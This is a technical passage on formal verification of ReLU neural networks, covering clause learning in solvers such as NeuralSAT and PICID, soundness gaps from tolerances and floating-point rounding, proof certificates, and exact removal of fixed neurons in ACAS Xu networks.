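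The NeuralSAT verifier recalculates the bounds on all neurons after each choice, using linear bound propagation instead of Planet's fixed triangles. It then immediately assigns a phase to any undecided neuron whose new bounds lie on one side of zero. General-purpose SMT solvers usually avoid checking this exhaustively because it takes too long, but here it added only about 4% to the running time on average.

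The following example is theirs, with the variables renamed. The inputs are u, between −1 and 1, and v, between −2 and 2. Two ReLUs have pre-activations

p = 1 − 0.5u + 0.5v and q = u + v − 1,

and the output is ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) − 1. The task is to prove that the output is never positive.

- NeuralSAT tries making q's neuron inactive. The output is then at most −1, so no counterexample exists here, and the solver learns that the neuron must be active.
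- With q's neuron active, u + v is at least 1. This forces p to be at least 0.5, so p's neuron must be active too.
- With both active, the output is 1.5u + 0.5v − 3, which is at most −0.5. The query is UNSAT.

When the search ends, the solver has recorded both neurons as active, with none of its choices still in effect. Yet neither neuron is fixed. At u = 1 and v = −2, p is −0.5 and q is −2, so both are inactive. The recorded phases apply only to inputs that would violate the property, and no such inputs exist.

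On longer searches, NeuralSAT keeps a graph of which phase led to which. Suppose its third choice made neuron 5 inactive and its sixth made neuron 1 active, and these together force a contradiction. The solver traces the graph backwards and derives that either neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active. It then returns directly to the third choice, discards everything after it, and sets neuron 1 to inactive, since neuron 5 is still inactive there.

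NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It discards its choices, keeps the clauses it has learned, and begins again in a different order. On 60 hard image-classification queries, all UNSAT, it proved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without any.

Duong and colleagues present this as evidence for clause learning combined with restarts, but both versions learned clauses, so the test measures only the restarts. Some of the gain may come from trying another order. They expect that restarting without learned clauses would help little, but they didn't run that comparison.

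In the largest networks, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses involved only 16 neurons on average. Duong and colleagues stress that such a clause rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. But that is only one part in 65,536 of the whole space, so a search still needs a great many clauses or good bounds to finish.

Across all their benchmarks, NeuralSAT solved 547 queries and α-β-CROWN solved 585. α-β-CROWN was still ahead in the 2026 competition, where Ladner and colleagues list it first and NeuralSAT fourth among the 13 tools. A related verifier, *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), learns and manages its clauses asynchronously to save time, and was faster in most of their tests on ACAS Xu and MNIST.

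### Clauses from UNSAT proofs

Elastic filtering has to solve new linear programs to find which phases caused a conflict. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from the proof the solver has already produced.

When simplex finds a subproblem infeasible, it can supply a multiplier for each equation. The weighted sum of the equations is a single equation that the variables' bounds make impossible. In the earlier conflict, with h₂ and h₃ both inactive, that equation is

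h₃ − h₁ + b − 0.25 = 0.

The left side is at most −0.25 because h₃ ≤ 0, h₁ ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. The bound on h₁ comes from the network, and the bound on b comes from the query. Only the bound on h₃ comes from a choice of phase, so the clause is "h₃ is active". Elastic filtering found the same clause but used two extra linear programs.

In a longer search, the proof will include some bounds that the solver derived along the way. PICID looks up the proof of each one and repeats the analysis until only the original constraints and the chosen phases are left. It also removes derived bounds that the proof doesn't need, which makes the clauses shorter.

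PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. Isac and colleagues compared it with Marabou on four benchmarks, with both tools writing proofs in the same standard format and without parallel processing:

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers, Marabou | UNSAT answers, PICID | Average speedup on UNSAT queries that all tools solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 2.3 times |
| Cersyve | 7 | 8 | 2.7 times |
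| SafeNLP | 202 | 246 | 5.0 times |
| MNIST | 165 | 209 | 4.6 times |

Part of the speedup arises because writing proofs in the standard format slows Marabou, the baseline. When Marabou wrote proofs in its own format, PICID was 1.6 to 3.9 times faster. PICID also has a new SAT solver and a different rule for choosing splits, so the speedup can't all be attributed to the clauses. On satisfiable queries, PICID ranged from 2.9 times faster to about 1.5 times slower.

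With 16 cores, PICID raised its ACAS Xu total to 110 UNSAT answers. NeuralSAT found 135 on the same queries and was faster on average. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to bounding methods that PICID leaves out because their results are hard to prove in detail.

Proving phases for a whole network takes thousands of similar queries, so it would help to reuse clauses from one query in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) allows this when the new query is about the same network and its input and output constraints are at least as strict as the old ones. Any solution to the new query then also solves the old one, so a phase combination that failed before will fail again.

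An engineer who narrows the input domain and asks about the same neuron again can therefore keep all the clauses. A query about a different neuron has a different property, so it doesn't meet the condition. For example, the clause that h₃ is active came from assuming b ≤ 0. It would be wrong in a query about neuron c, because h₃ is inactive whenever x is negative.

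## When an UNSAT answer counts as a proof

A solver that reuses a clause in the wrong query can return UNSAT when a solution exists. Running the network on the witness exposes a false SAT, but a false UNSAT comes with no witness to check. Even a solver without bugs can return an UNSAT that doesn't prove the claim, because the query may be slightly weaker than the claim or because the solver or the network rounds its numbers.

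### Strict inequalities

To prove that a ReLU is dead, we want to check whether its output v can be nonzero. Marabou, like many tools based on linear programming, can't express v ≠ 0, so Gokulanathan and colleagues checked whether v ≥ ε was possible instead, with ε = 0.01 in their main experiment.

UNSAT then proves that v stays below 0.01, not that it is zero. If the pre-activation of the neuron with five inputs between 0 and 1 were their sum minus 4.995, its largest output would be 0.005, so the query would be UNSAT and the tool would remove the neuron. If the next layer multiplied this output by 20, the removal would change a later pre-activation by up to 0.1. Gokulanathan and colleagues call their simplified networks "completely equivalent" to the originals, but their queries don't strictly prove this.

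Checking for outputs above ε instead of above zero probably did little harm. The researchers tried various values of ε on one ACAS Xu network and removed almost the same neurons each time, with small differences because different queries timed out. They concluded that neurons tend to be either dead or capable of large outputs. If many of the removed neurons had small positive outputs, a lower ε should have exposed some of them. The similar results are good evidence about the network as a whole, but they don't prove that any particular neuron is dead.

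One of two ways to avoid the tolerance is to include 0 in the query, as with neuron b, and ask whether the pre-activation z can satisfy z ≥ 0. The query has to use z because every input satisfies v ≥ 0. This again misses dead neurons whose pre-activation reaches 0. Gokulanathan and colleagues introduce their method with such a neuron. It computes the difference between two values that are always equal, so z is 0 everywhere and the query is SAT.

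The other method is to maximise z and compare the solver's upper bound with 0. A bound of 0 or less proves that the neuron is always inactive, even if z reaches 0. The check may still fail when the true maximum is exactly 0, because a floating-point solver may return 0.000000001 instead.

Verification with exact arithmetic can still require a tolerance. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions but replaces a strict inequality with a slightly stronger one. In its example, y₁ and y₂ are each at most 1/4, and the task is to show that m = 1/2 − y₁ − y₂ is never negative. The query uses m ≤ −1/12 in place of m < 0, so UNSAT proves only that m is above −1/12. Bounding m directly proves the full claim, because y₁ + y₂ is at most 1/2 and m is therefore at least 0.

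### Rounding inside the solver

Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large query can take millions of pivots. Each pivot can add a rounding error. After every 5,000 pivots, their program recalculated the basic variables from the original equations and added up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations in a short series of pivots. Most of their experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

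These checks keep the equations from drifting far, but they don't test the UNSAT answer itself. If a variable misses its bound by very little, an error much smaller than 10⁻⁶ can decide whether simplex returns UNSAT. This is why Katz and colleagues state that the safeguards don't guarantee soundness.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found efficient ways to produce examples on which such errors led two verifiers to give unsound results.

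### The network that actually runs

Even if the solver makes no rounding errors, its proof is about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network usually rounds after every operation.

Single precision, the default in most machine-learning libraries, can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −0.5 and sums the terms 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The true pre-activation is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If the program adds the terms from left to right and then the bias, it gets −0.5, and the neuron is inactive. If it adds the two large terms first, it gets 0.5, and the neuron is active.

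The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, and can vary from run to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* tests eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of addition. All eight verified a network that violates the property when it runs at a different precision. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have prevented this, because the network does have the property when it is computed exactly.

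Those networks were designed to mislead verifiers, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The experiments used a certifier that computes exactly, and has itself been formally proved correct, to certify that no small change to an image can alter its label. On three normally trained classifiers, a search over ordinary images found no false certificates at the standard sizes of change. Murray then altered the MNIST classifier so that large values cancel in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray's search found that at least 24 of those certificates were false.

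Murray accounts for rounding by keeping the proof about the ideal network and separately bounding how far rounding can move the deployed network's values. The same idea works for phases. Let δ be the largest possible difference between a neuron's ideal and deployed pre-activations on the domain, and let l and u be its proved lower and upper bounds. The deployed neuron is always inactive if u ≤ −δ and always active if l ≥ δ. Only the weighted sum matters, because the ReLU itself causes no rounding.

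For a rough idea of δ, take a neuron with 50 exact inputs whose weighted terms have absolute values that add up to at most 10. In single precision, the standard error bound is about

50 × (6 × 10⁻⁸) × 10 = 3 × 10⁻⁵,

whatever the order of addition, provided nothing overflows. An upper bound of −0.001 on the pre-activation leaves plenty of room. A neuron that touches 0 has no room at all. Deeper neurons also inherit errors from earlier layers, so their δ is larger.

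If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, interval arithmetic can also bound its result. The interval calculation must use that order and the same precision, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the resulting interval contains the value the deployed program computes.

One could also verify the program code directly, but the tools aren't ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs containing neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and the wrong one on 3%. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

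### Certificates

A verifier is a large, heavily optimised program. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note that proving such a program correct is usually intractable, and they recommend certificates instead. The verifier records why it answered UNSAT, and a much simpler program checks the record. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can't make a false UNSAT answer pass.

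Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that follows the solver's search. The branches are case splits, and each leaf holds a short proof that the linear constraints there contradict one another.

The proof at a leaf is a list of multipliers, one per equation, like those PICID uses to derive its clauses. If each equation has 0 on its right-hand side, the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is negative for all values within the variables' bounds. Any solution would make that sum 0, so no solution exists. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Simplex can supply them with little extra work, because every row of its tableau is already a weighted sum of the original equations.

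Isac and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs in a row. With the variables renamed, the inputs are u, between 2 and 3, and v, between −1 and 1, and the network computes

p = u − v,  h = ReLU(p),  q = −2h,  y = ReLU(q).

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

- The first ReLU is inactive. This requires p ≤ 0, but u − v is at least 1.
- The first is active and the second is inactive. Then y = 0, but the query requires at least 0.25.
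- Both are active, so h = p, y = q and q ≥ 0.

For the last leaf, the certificate gives these multipliers, with 0 for the equations not shown:

| Equation | Multiplier | Left-hand side after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| u − v − p = 0 | −2 | −2u + 2v + 2p |
| −2h − q = 0 | 1 | −2h − q |
| p − h = 0 | −2 | −2p + 2h |
| Sum | | −2u + 2v − q |

Since u is at least 2, v is at most 1 and q is at least 0, the sum is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It can't equal 0, so this leaf has no solution.

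The checker multiplies, adds and compares numbers, without needing to search or divide. It must also confirm that the top of the tree matches the original query and that every split covers both phases of a ReLU in the network. Otherwise, it could accept a certificate that omits the branch containing a solution.

Solvers also derive bounds from the ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is at most 5 too. No weighted sum of the linear equations can justify this step, so the certificate records it as a separate lemma. The lemma includes the name of the rule the solver used, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

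Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had found UNSAT. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, from 16 queries. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a more precise SMT solver, which proved every one infeasible in under 20 seconds. So some of Marabou's certificates contained errors, but the checks found no wrong UNSAT answers. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

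These certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof recording begins. This gap is significant for phase proofs because simple bounds settle many neurons before any search starts. For those neurons, we can repeat the bound calculation in exact arithmetic. Even a valid certificate can leave the phase unproven if the query was badly chosen. If the query was v ≥ 0.01, for example, the certificate proves only that v stays below 0.01.

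### Checking the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could make some of the same kinds of error as the solver. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

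The proof works upwards from the leaves. The Farkas lemma rules out a solution at each leaf. At a split, any solution to the larger problem must also solve one of the two smaller ones, since a ReLU is always in at least one of its phases. If neither smaller problem has a solution, neither does the larger one.

The checker accepted all 456 certificates in their tests, but it was slow. These are the average times per query:

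| | Vehicle collision network, 137 ReLUs | Robot navigation network, 32 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

Desmartin and colleagues tested only small networks and certificates under 5MB, and they switched off Marabou's proofs for bounds derived from ReLUs. Their results therefore don't show how long the checker would take on the much larger certificates from ACAS Xu. Still, an engineer only has to check the UNSAT answers that will lead to a change in the network.

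### Smaller certificates

Certificates can be very large because they record the whole tree of splits. If every UNSAT query had a reasonably short certificate, then NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Many certificates are longer than necessary because the solver records lemmas that it never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the contradiction at each leaf, finds the lemmas it depends on, then the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest.

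They then look for slack in the remaining proofs. In the leaf above, the weighted sum was at most −2, but any negative upper bound would have been enough. Suppose a lemma had supplied one of the bounds and lowered the sum by 1. Without it, the sum would still be at most −1, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma.

Across six benchmarks, their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to query-solving time. Most of the reduction in size came from deleting unused lemmas. On ACAS Xu, this removed 80% of the 302,000 leaves and lemmas in an average certificate, and also looking for slack raised the figure to 82%.

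Marabou can delete lemmas while searching, which also saves memory. With a 16GB limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT. When it deleted unused lemmas, it never ran out of memory and proved 107 UNSAT, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit.

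## What can be changed once a phase is proved

A sound UNSAT answer to a segment-membership query proves that a neuron's activation function is linear for every input in the domain D. An engineer can then replace the function with its formula on that segment, y = aᵢz + bᵢ. For a ReLU there are two cases:

- If the neuron is always inactive, its output becomes the constant 0.
- If the neuron is always active, its output becomes z.

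For every x in D, the new formula gives the same value as the old one, so later neurons receive the same inputs and the network's output stays the same. The two networks can differ outside D. For example, the absolute-value network simplifies to an output of x on the domain from 0 to 1, which is wrong at x = −0.5. A program that uses the simplified network should check that each input lies in D.

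### Merging a neuron into the next layer

An always-inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next layer, so we can delete it along with all its weights. A clipped unit stuck at 1 contributes a constant, which we add to the next layer's biases. An always-active neuron's output still varies with the input, so Lahav and Katz remove the neuron by substitution.

Let v be the neuron, now a plain weighted sum, and let u be a pre-activation that it feeds:

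v = bᵥ + Σ cᵢxᵢ  and  u = bᵤ + c·v + Σ dⱼyⱼ.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

u = (bᵤ + c·bᵥ) + Σ c·cᵢ·xᵢ + Σ dⱼyⱼ.

The value of u is the same, but its formula no longer includes v. Once we have done this for every neuron that v feeds, v has no outgoing connections and we can delete it.

Take the earlier network with second-layer pre-activations a = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, b = 0.25 + h₁ − h₃ and c = h₁ − 0.5, and suppose its output is ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(b) + ReLU(c). The first two neurons are always active, so the output becomes

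2 + h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃ + ReLU(h₁ − 0.5).

Both versions give 1.5 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. Two of the three second-layer neurons are gone, but the output now depends on h₁, h₂ and h₃ through connections that skip a layer.

### Fewer neurons can mean more weights

Lahav and Katz measure their savings in neurons. Counting weights can give the opposite result. The counts below are simple arithmetic for a layer of 50 neurons between two other layers of 50, as in ACAS Xu, and don't come from their paper:

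| Change to the layer | Weights removed | Direct connections added, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 1 inactive neuron | 100 | 0 |
| Merge 1 active neuron | 100 | 2,500 |
| Merge 25 active neurons | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Merge all 50, if all are active | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The first merge in a layer can connect every neuron in the previous layer to every neuron in the next, which adds many weights. Later merges in the same layer only adjust those weights. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so merging a single active neuron in a middle layer could make the network 18% larger.

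Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, give the general rule that merging n active neurons saves parameters only when n(p + 1 + q) is more than pq, where p and q are the numbers of neurons in the neighbouring layers. For layers of equal width, about half the neurons must be active. In two networks, they merged neurons that were active on all or most of a set of samples. Merging only those active on every sample made both networks larger. To get back to the original size, they had to include neurons active on just 60% of samples in one network and 55% in the other. When they merged only in layers where the rule predicted a saving, both networks shrank at every threshold.

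Those merges are only approximate, since no set of samples can prove a phase. Dobler and Lemmerich use "lossless" to mean that accuracy didn't fall. They also looked for neurons that are provably always active, using a test that needs no solver. Beyond the first hidden layer, a neuron is always active if its weights and bias are all non-negative, since ReLU outputs are never negative. None of their 61 networks contained one, and they conclude that such neurons are too rare to be useful. But this test is much weaker than a phase query and would miss neuron a, which is always active even though both its weights are −1.

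Whether the extra weights matter depends on the purpose. Each ReLU that a verifier no longer has to split on makes verification easier, even if the linear part of the network grows. On a device with little memory, keeping the neuron may be better.

### Merging without skipping a layer

Serra and colleagues avoid new connections by merging active neurons into others in the same layer. Suppose three always-active neurons have pre-activations

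u + v + 3,  u − v + 3,  2u + 5,

with u and v between −1 and 1. The third is the sum of the first two, minus 1. If a neuron in the next layer gives the third a weight of w, we can add w to its weights on the first two, subtract w from its bias, and delete the third.

The method can remove always-active neurons whenever their weight vectors are linearly dependent. If a layer has q inputs, at most q of its neurons can have linearly independent weight vectors, so it never needs more than q always-active neurons. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so five are enough. In a deeper layer with 50 inputs, the method might not remove any active neurons unless the previous layer has already shrunk.

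If every neuron in a layer is fixed, Serra and colleagues fold the layer into the next one. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, the network's output is constant, so no hidden layers are needed. On the larger MNIST classifiers, where about 20% of the neurons were removable, their method removed about 40% of the connections.

They also compared these removals with magnitude pruning, a common method that deletes the smallest weights. Some connections to always-inactive neurons had such large weights that magnitude pruning would keep them until it had deleted 99% of the network, even though they don't affect the output. When both methods deleted the same number of connections, magnitude pruning kept 18% of those that the exact method removed.

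REDNet, the tool described in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, replaces always-active neurons with new ones. Suppose k always-active neurons feed a layer of n neurons. Their total contribution to each of the n neurons is a linear function of their own inputs. REDNet computes each of these n functions with one new always-active neuron, so n neurons replace the original k and no connection skips a layer.

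The new neurons are still ReLUs, so they must always be active too. In the paper's example, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, three active neurons feed two outputs. Their combined contributions are

m₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1  and  m₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7.

The second is never below 3, but the first, m₁, can fall to −1, and a ReLU would change its negative values. REDNet therefore raises the bias of m₁ from 1 to 2, so that its minimum is 0, and subtracts 1 in the output to compensate. This leaves two neurons instead of three.

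The merge reduces the layer only if k is greater than n. A single active neuron feeding 50 others would become 50 neurons, so REDNet doesn't help with the worst case in the table. REDNet starts at the last hidden layer, where n is the number of outputs, and works backwards. By the time it reaches an earlier layer, the next one is often already small.

In 2023, the researchers tested REDNet on 12 image classifiers with about 30 robustness queries each. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The largest classifier went from 286,820 ReLUs to an average of 7,207 in 3.5 seconds. They then ran three verifiers of the time on the original and reduced networks:

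| Verifier | Average speedup | Further effect |
|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 1.52 times | proved 11 more properties |
| VeriNet | 1.65 times | could also read two networks that it didn't support before |
| PRIMA | 1.99 times | proved 11 of 24 properties on the largest network, up from none |

The speedups are much smaller than the reductions in size because REDNet removes the easy neurons and keeps all the undecided ReLUs, which cause the splitting. REDNet also turns convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights many times, into fully connected layers that are sometimes slower to compute.

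These networks cannot generally replace the originals, because each is valid only for small changes to one image. Even for those inputs, merging changes the order and number of additions, so the deployed network may round differently.

Substitution can also weaken a verifier's relaxation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* uses a relaxation that represents products of values in neighbouring layers. Replacing active neurons with their linear formulas introduces products of values from layers further apart, which the relaxation doesn't represent, so the method bounds them instead. The substitution cut computing time by more than half in many cases, but the method certified fewer images with it in a small test.

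Replacing a neuron with its proved linear phase is only one way to rewrite a network exactly. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) proves that if two non-degenerate ReLU networks compute the same function on a box, a set of algebraic rules can turn one into the other, after rescaling their inputs and outputs. A smaller equivalent network may therefore exist even when no neuron stays in one phase, though the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

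### Removing neurons that do change phase

Lahav and Katz define three weaker conditions under which a linear function can replace a ReLU that isn't fixed.

**Forward redundancy.** A neuron is k-forward-redundant if the replacement changes no values k layers later, whatever the input. Values in between may change. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the first hidden layer computes y₁ = y₂ = ReLU(x), and the output is

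ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(y₁ − y₂).

Both y₁ and y₂ change phase at x = 0. If we replace y₁ with 0, then at x = 0.6 the difference y₁ − y₂ changes from 0 to −0.6. But the next ReLU outputs 0 for both values, so the change goes no further. Lahav and Katz count weighted sums and activations as separate layers, so y₁ is 2-forward-redundant by their formal definition. In their illustration, they count to the last layer that differs, which gives a number one lower. A fixed neuron is 0-forward-redundant, because even its own output stays the same.

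**Result-preserving redundancy** means that removing a neuron never changes the predicted label, which may be enough for a classifier. Lahav and Katz give an example of a network with one input that predicts label 1 whenever the input is above 0.1. One of its ReLUs is active only above 0.2, and its only effect is to increase label 1's lead. At an input of 0.5, removing this ReLU lowers label 1's score from 1.3 to 1.0 and raises the other label's from 0.3 to 0.6, so the network still predicts label 1.

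A changed network that preserves only the advice may not preserve the scores. The first ACAS Xu property limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500, so proving it for the original network doesn't prove it for the changed one.

**Relaxed redundancy.** Here the engineer accepts a small error. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line with the smallest maximum error is

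y = u·z/(u − l) − l·u/(2(u − l)).

It runs parallel to the sloping edge of Ehlers's triangle, at half the height above zero. The line is too high at z = 0 and too low at z = l and z = u, by the same amount each time:

−l·u/(2(u − l)).

Any change to the slope or height makes at least one of these three errors larger. For l = −0.1 and u = 1, the error is 0.1/2.2, or about 0.045. Replacing the ReLU with z would give an error of up to 0.1, and replacing it with 0 would give an error of up to 1. A neuron counts as relaxed-redundant if the error is below a threshold the user chooses. Checking this requires only sound bounds on z, not another query.

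Errors from several replacements add up, so small errors in early layers can produce a large error bound at the output. If earlier replacements have shifted a neuron's pre-activation by at most e, and its own replacement line has a maximum error of e′, the total error is at most e + e′, because the line's slope is less than 1 and the shift therefore changes its value by at most e. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights. If 20 inputs each have an error of 0.045 and a weight of 0.5, the next pre-activation could be wrong by 0.45.

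*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* also trades exactness for speed. It shifts the biases of almost stable neurons, then merges similar activation patterns. Some optimisation problems ran 40% to 50% faster with the altered networks, and their solutions were close to those for the original networks. The method does not prove that the altered and original networks are equivalent.

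### Comparing two copies of the network

Bounds on one pre-activation can't establish forward or result-preserving redundancy, because both depend on what later layers do with the change. Lahav and Katz therefore give the verifier two copies of the network with the same input. One copy is the original, and in the other a linear function replaces the candidate neuron. The query then depends on the condition:

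- For forward redundancy, can any value k layers later differ between the copies?
- For result-preserving redundancy, can the copies predict different labels?

UNSAT proves the condition, though only to within a tolerance ε if the solver can't express "different" exactly, as with dead neurons.

The two copies can share everything before the candidate neuron and the other neurons in its layer, but the query must include two versions of every later layer up to the point where it compares the copies. For a neuron in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, a phase query involves no earlier ReLUs, while a two-copy query that compares the outputs involves 550 ReLUs. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the phase query involves 250 earlier ReLUs and the two-copy query involves 300 ReLUs. It makes sense to try the phase query first, as Lahav and Katz do.

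*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

Even so, two-copy queries are practical on some small image networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses them to find circuits, subsets of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour. The method sets one component at a time to zero and leaves it there if α-β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay within a tolerance of the original for all small changes to the chosen images. A complete search took 3 to 50 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. Searches that tested only samples took less than a second, but their circuits stayed within the tolerance for all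 those changes in only 10% to 47% of cases.

### Removing several neurons together

Fixed neurons can all go at once, because replacing one doesn't affect the phase proofs for the others.

The weaker conditions don't have this property. In the example with output ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(y₁ − y₂), replacing y₁ with 0 leaves the output unchanged. So does replacing y₂ with 0, since the output is then ReLU(y₁), which has the same value. But each proof holds only while the other neuron is still in place, and replacing both makes the output always 0.

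One solution is to remove a neuron as soon as its query succeeds and run the next query on the altered network. After y₁ is removed, the query for y₂ returns SAT, so y₂ stays. This is safe whether the networks must agree exactly or only on labels, because if each network agrees with the one before it, the last agrees with the first. However, each query has to wait for the previous one to finish.

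Lahav and Katz instead tested the result-preserving candidates separately, used simulations to choose a set that seemed safe to remove together, and checked the whole set with one final query. This worked on 75% of the small ACAS Xu sub-domains they tried. On the rest they had a similar number of candidates but no proof that they could remove the chosen set.

Testing neurons one at a time can also miss removals. If an output contains the term y₁ − y₂ and the two neurons' outputs are always equal, removing either neuron changes the output but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a one-at-a-time search leaves no such removable group if adding components back to an acceptable circuit always keeps it acceptable. Without that condition, the search may stop at a network that is still larger than necessary.

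## What the queries found on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Two studies used phase queries to shrink the ACAS Xu networks. Gokulanathan and colleagues proved that about 4% of all neurons were dead over the whole input domain. Lahav and Katz later divided the domain into small boxes and found that about 70% of neurons were fixed in an average box. Both groups used the Marabou verifier with a limit of four hours per query.

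### Dead neurons over the whole domain

Gokulanathan and colleagues ran their tool, NNSimplify, on all 45 networks. It tested each network on 20,000 random inputs, then sent Marabou one query about each neuron whose output was always zero in the tests (with the tolerance of 0.01 described earlier):

| | Neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons in the 45 networks | 13,500 | 100% |
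| Candidates left after simulation | 1,069 | 7.9% |
| UNSAT: dead | 535 | 4.0% |
| SAT: not dead | 15 | 0.1% |
| Timed out | 519 | 3.8% |

Simulation eliminated 92% of the neurons with very little computation. The queries required far more. The 519 that timed out alone used 2,076 hours of solver time, about 12 weeks on one machine.

Nearly half the queries gave no answer, so 4% is a lower limit on the share of dead neurons. The upper limit is 7.8%, or 1,054 neurons, which would be the total if all 519 unanswered candidates were dead. The remaining neurons can't be dead, because they either had a non-zero output in a simulation or were among the 15 with SAT answers.

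The queries that timed out aren't a random sample of the candidates, so the true figure may not be close to 7.8%, even though 97% of the queries that finished were UNSAT. A neuron that becomes active only in a tiny corner of the domain can pass 20,000 random tests, and the solver may also struggle to find that corner.

In most networks, between 11 and 15 of the 300 neurons could be removed. The most that could be removed from any network was 29, which gives the paper's headline figure of 10%. The percentage of weights removed is larger because each neuron has weights on both its inputs and its outputs. Deleting 4% of the neurons in every layer removes about 8% of the weights.

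### Adding always-active neurons

Lahav and Katz ran their own tool on the same 45 networks. It also looked for always-active neurons, and for neurons that a linear function could replace with a small error. Each row below includes the neurons from the rows above it, except that the last three rows are alternatives to one another:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on the output error |
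|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | 4.0% | 0 |
| Also always active | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also replaceable with an error of at most 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| With an error of at most 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| With an error of at most 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Always-active neurons added only 3.5% to the number of neurons removed, or about 19 across all 45 networks.

Accepting errors didn't help much either. The loosest threshold removed fewer than one extra neuron per hundred, and at that threshold the bound on the output error was too large to be useful. Lahav and Katz say that their error bounds are far from tight, so the real errors may be much smaller.

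### Cutting the domain into boxes

A neuron that changes phase over the whole domain may still stay in one phase on each part of it. For example, if we cut the domain of the absolute-value network at 0, both neurons stay in one phase on each side.

Lahav and Katz applied this idea to ACAS Xu. They halved each of the five input ranges three times, giving eight parts per input and 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. According to the slides for their talk, this was the input space of a single ACAS Xu network, so the experiment doesn't cover the other 44.

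The boxes are not especially small. If the domain is the one in property 7, each box covers 7,595 feet of distance, 45 degrees for each of the two angles, and a speed range about 140 to 150 feet per second wide for each aircraft.

For each box, the search for fixed neurons had three steps:

1. **Bounds.** The MILP solver Gurobi computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, with a limit of 10 seconds per problem. Neurons whose bounds settle their phase are removed at once.
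2. **Simulation.** The tool runs the network on 100,000 inputs and rules out every neuron that appears in both phases.
3. **Verification.** Marabou answers a phase query about each neuron that is still a candidate, with a limit of four hours.

With 300 neurons and two bounds for each, the first step takes at most 100 minutes per box. Lahav and Katz ran it on all 32,768 boxes, and it fixed an average of 67.3% of the neurons.

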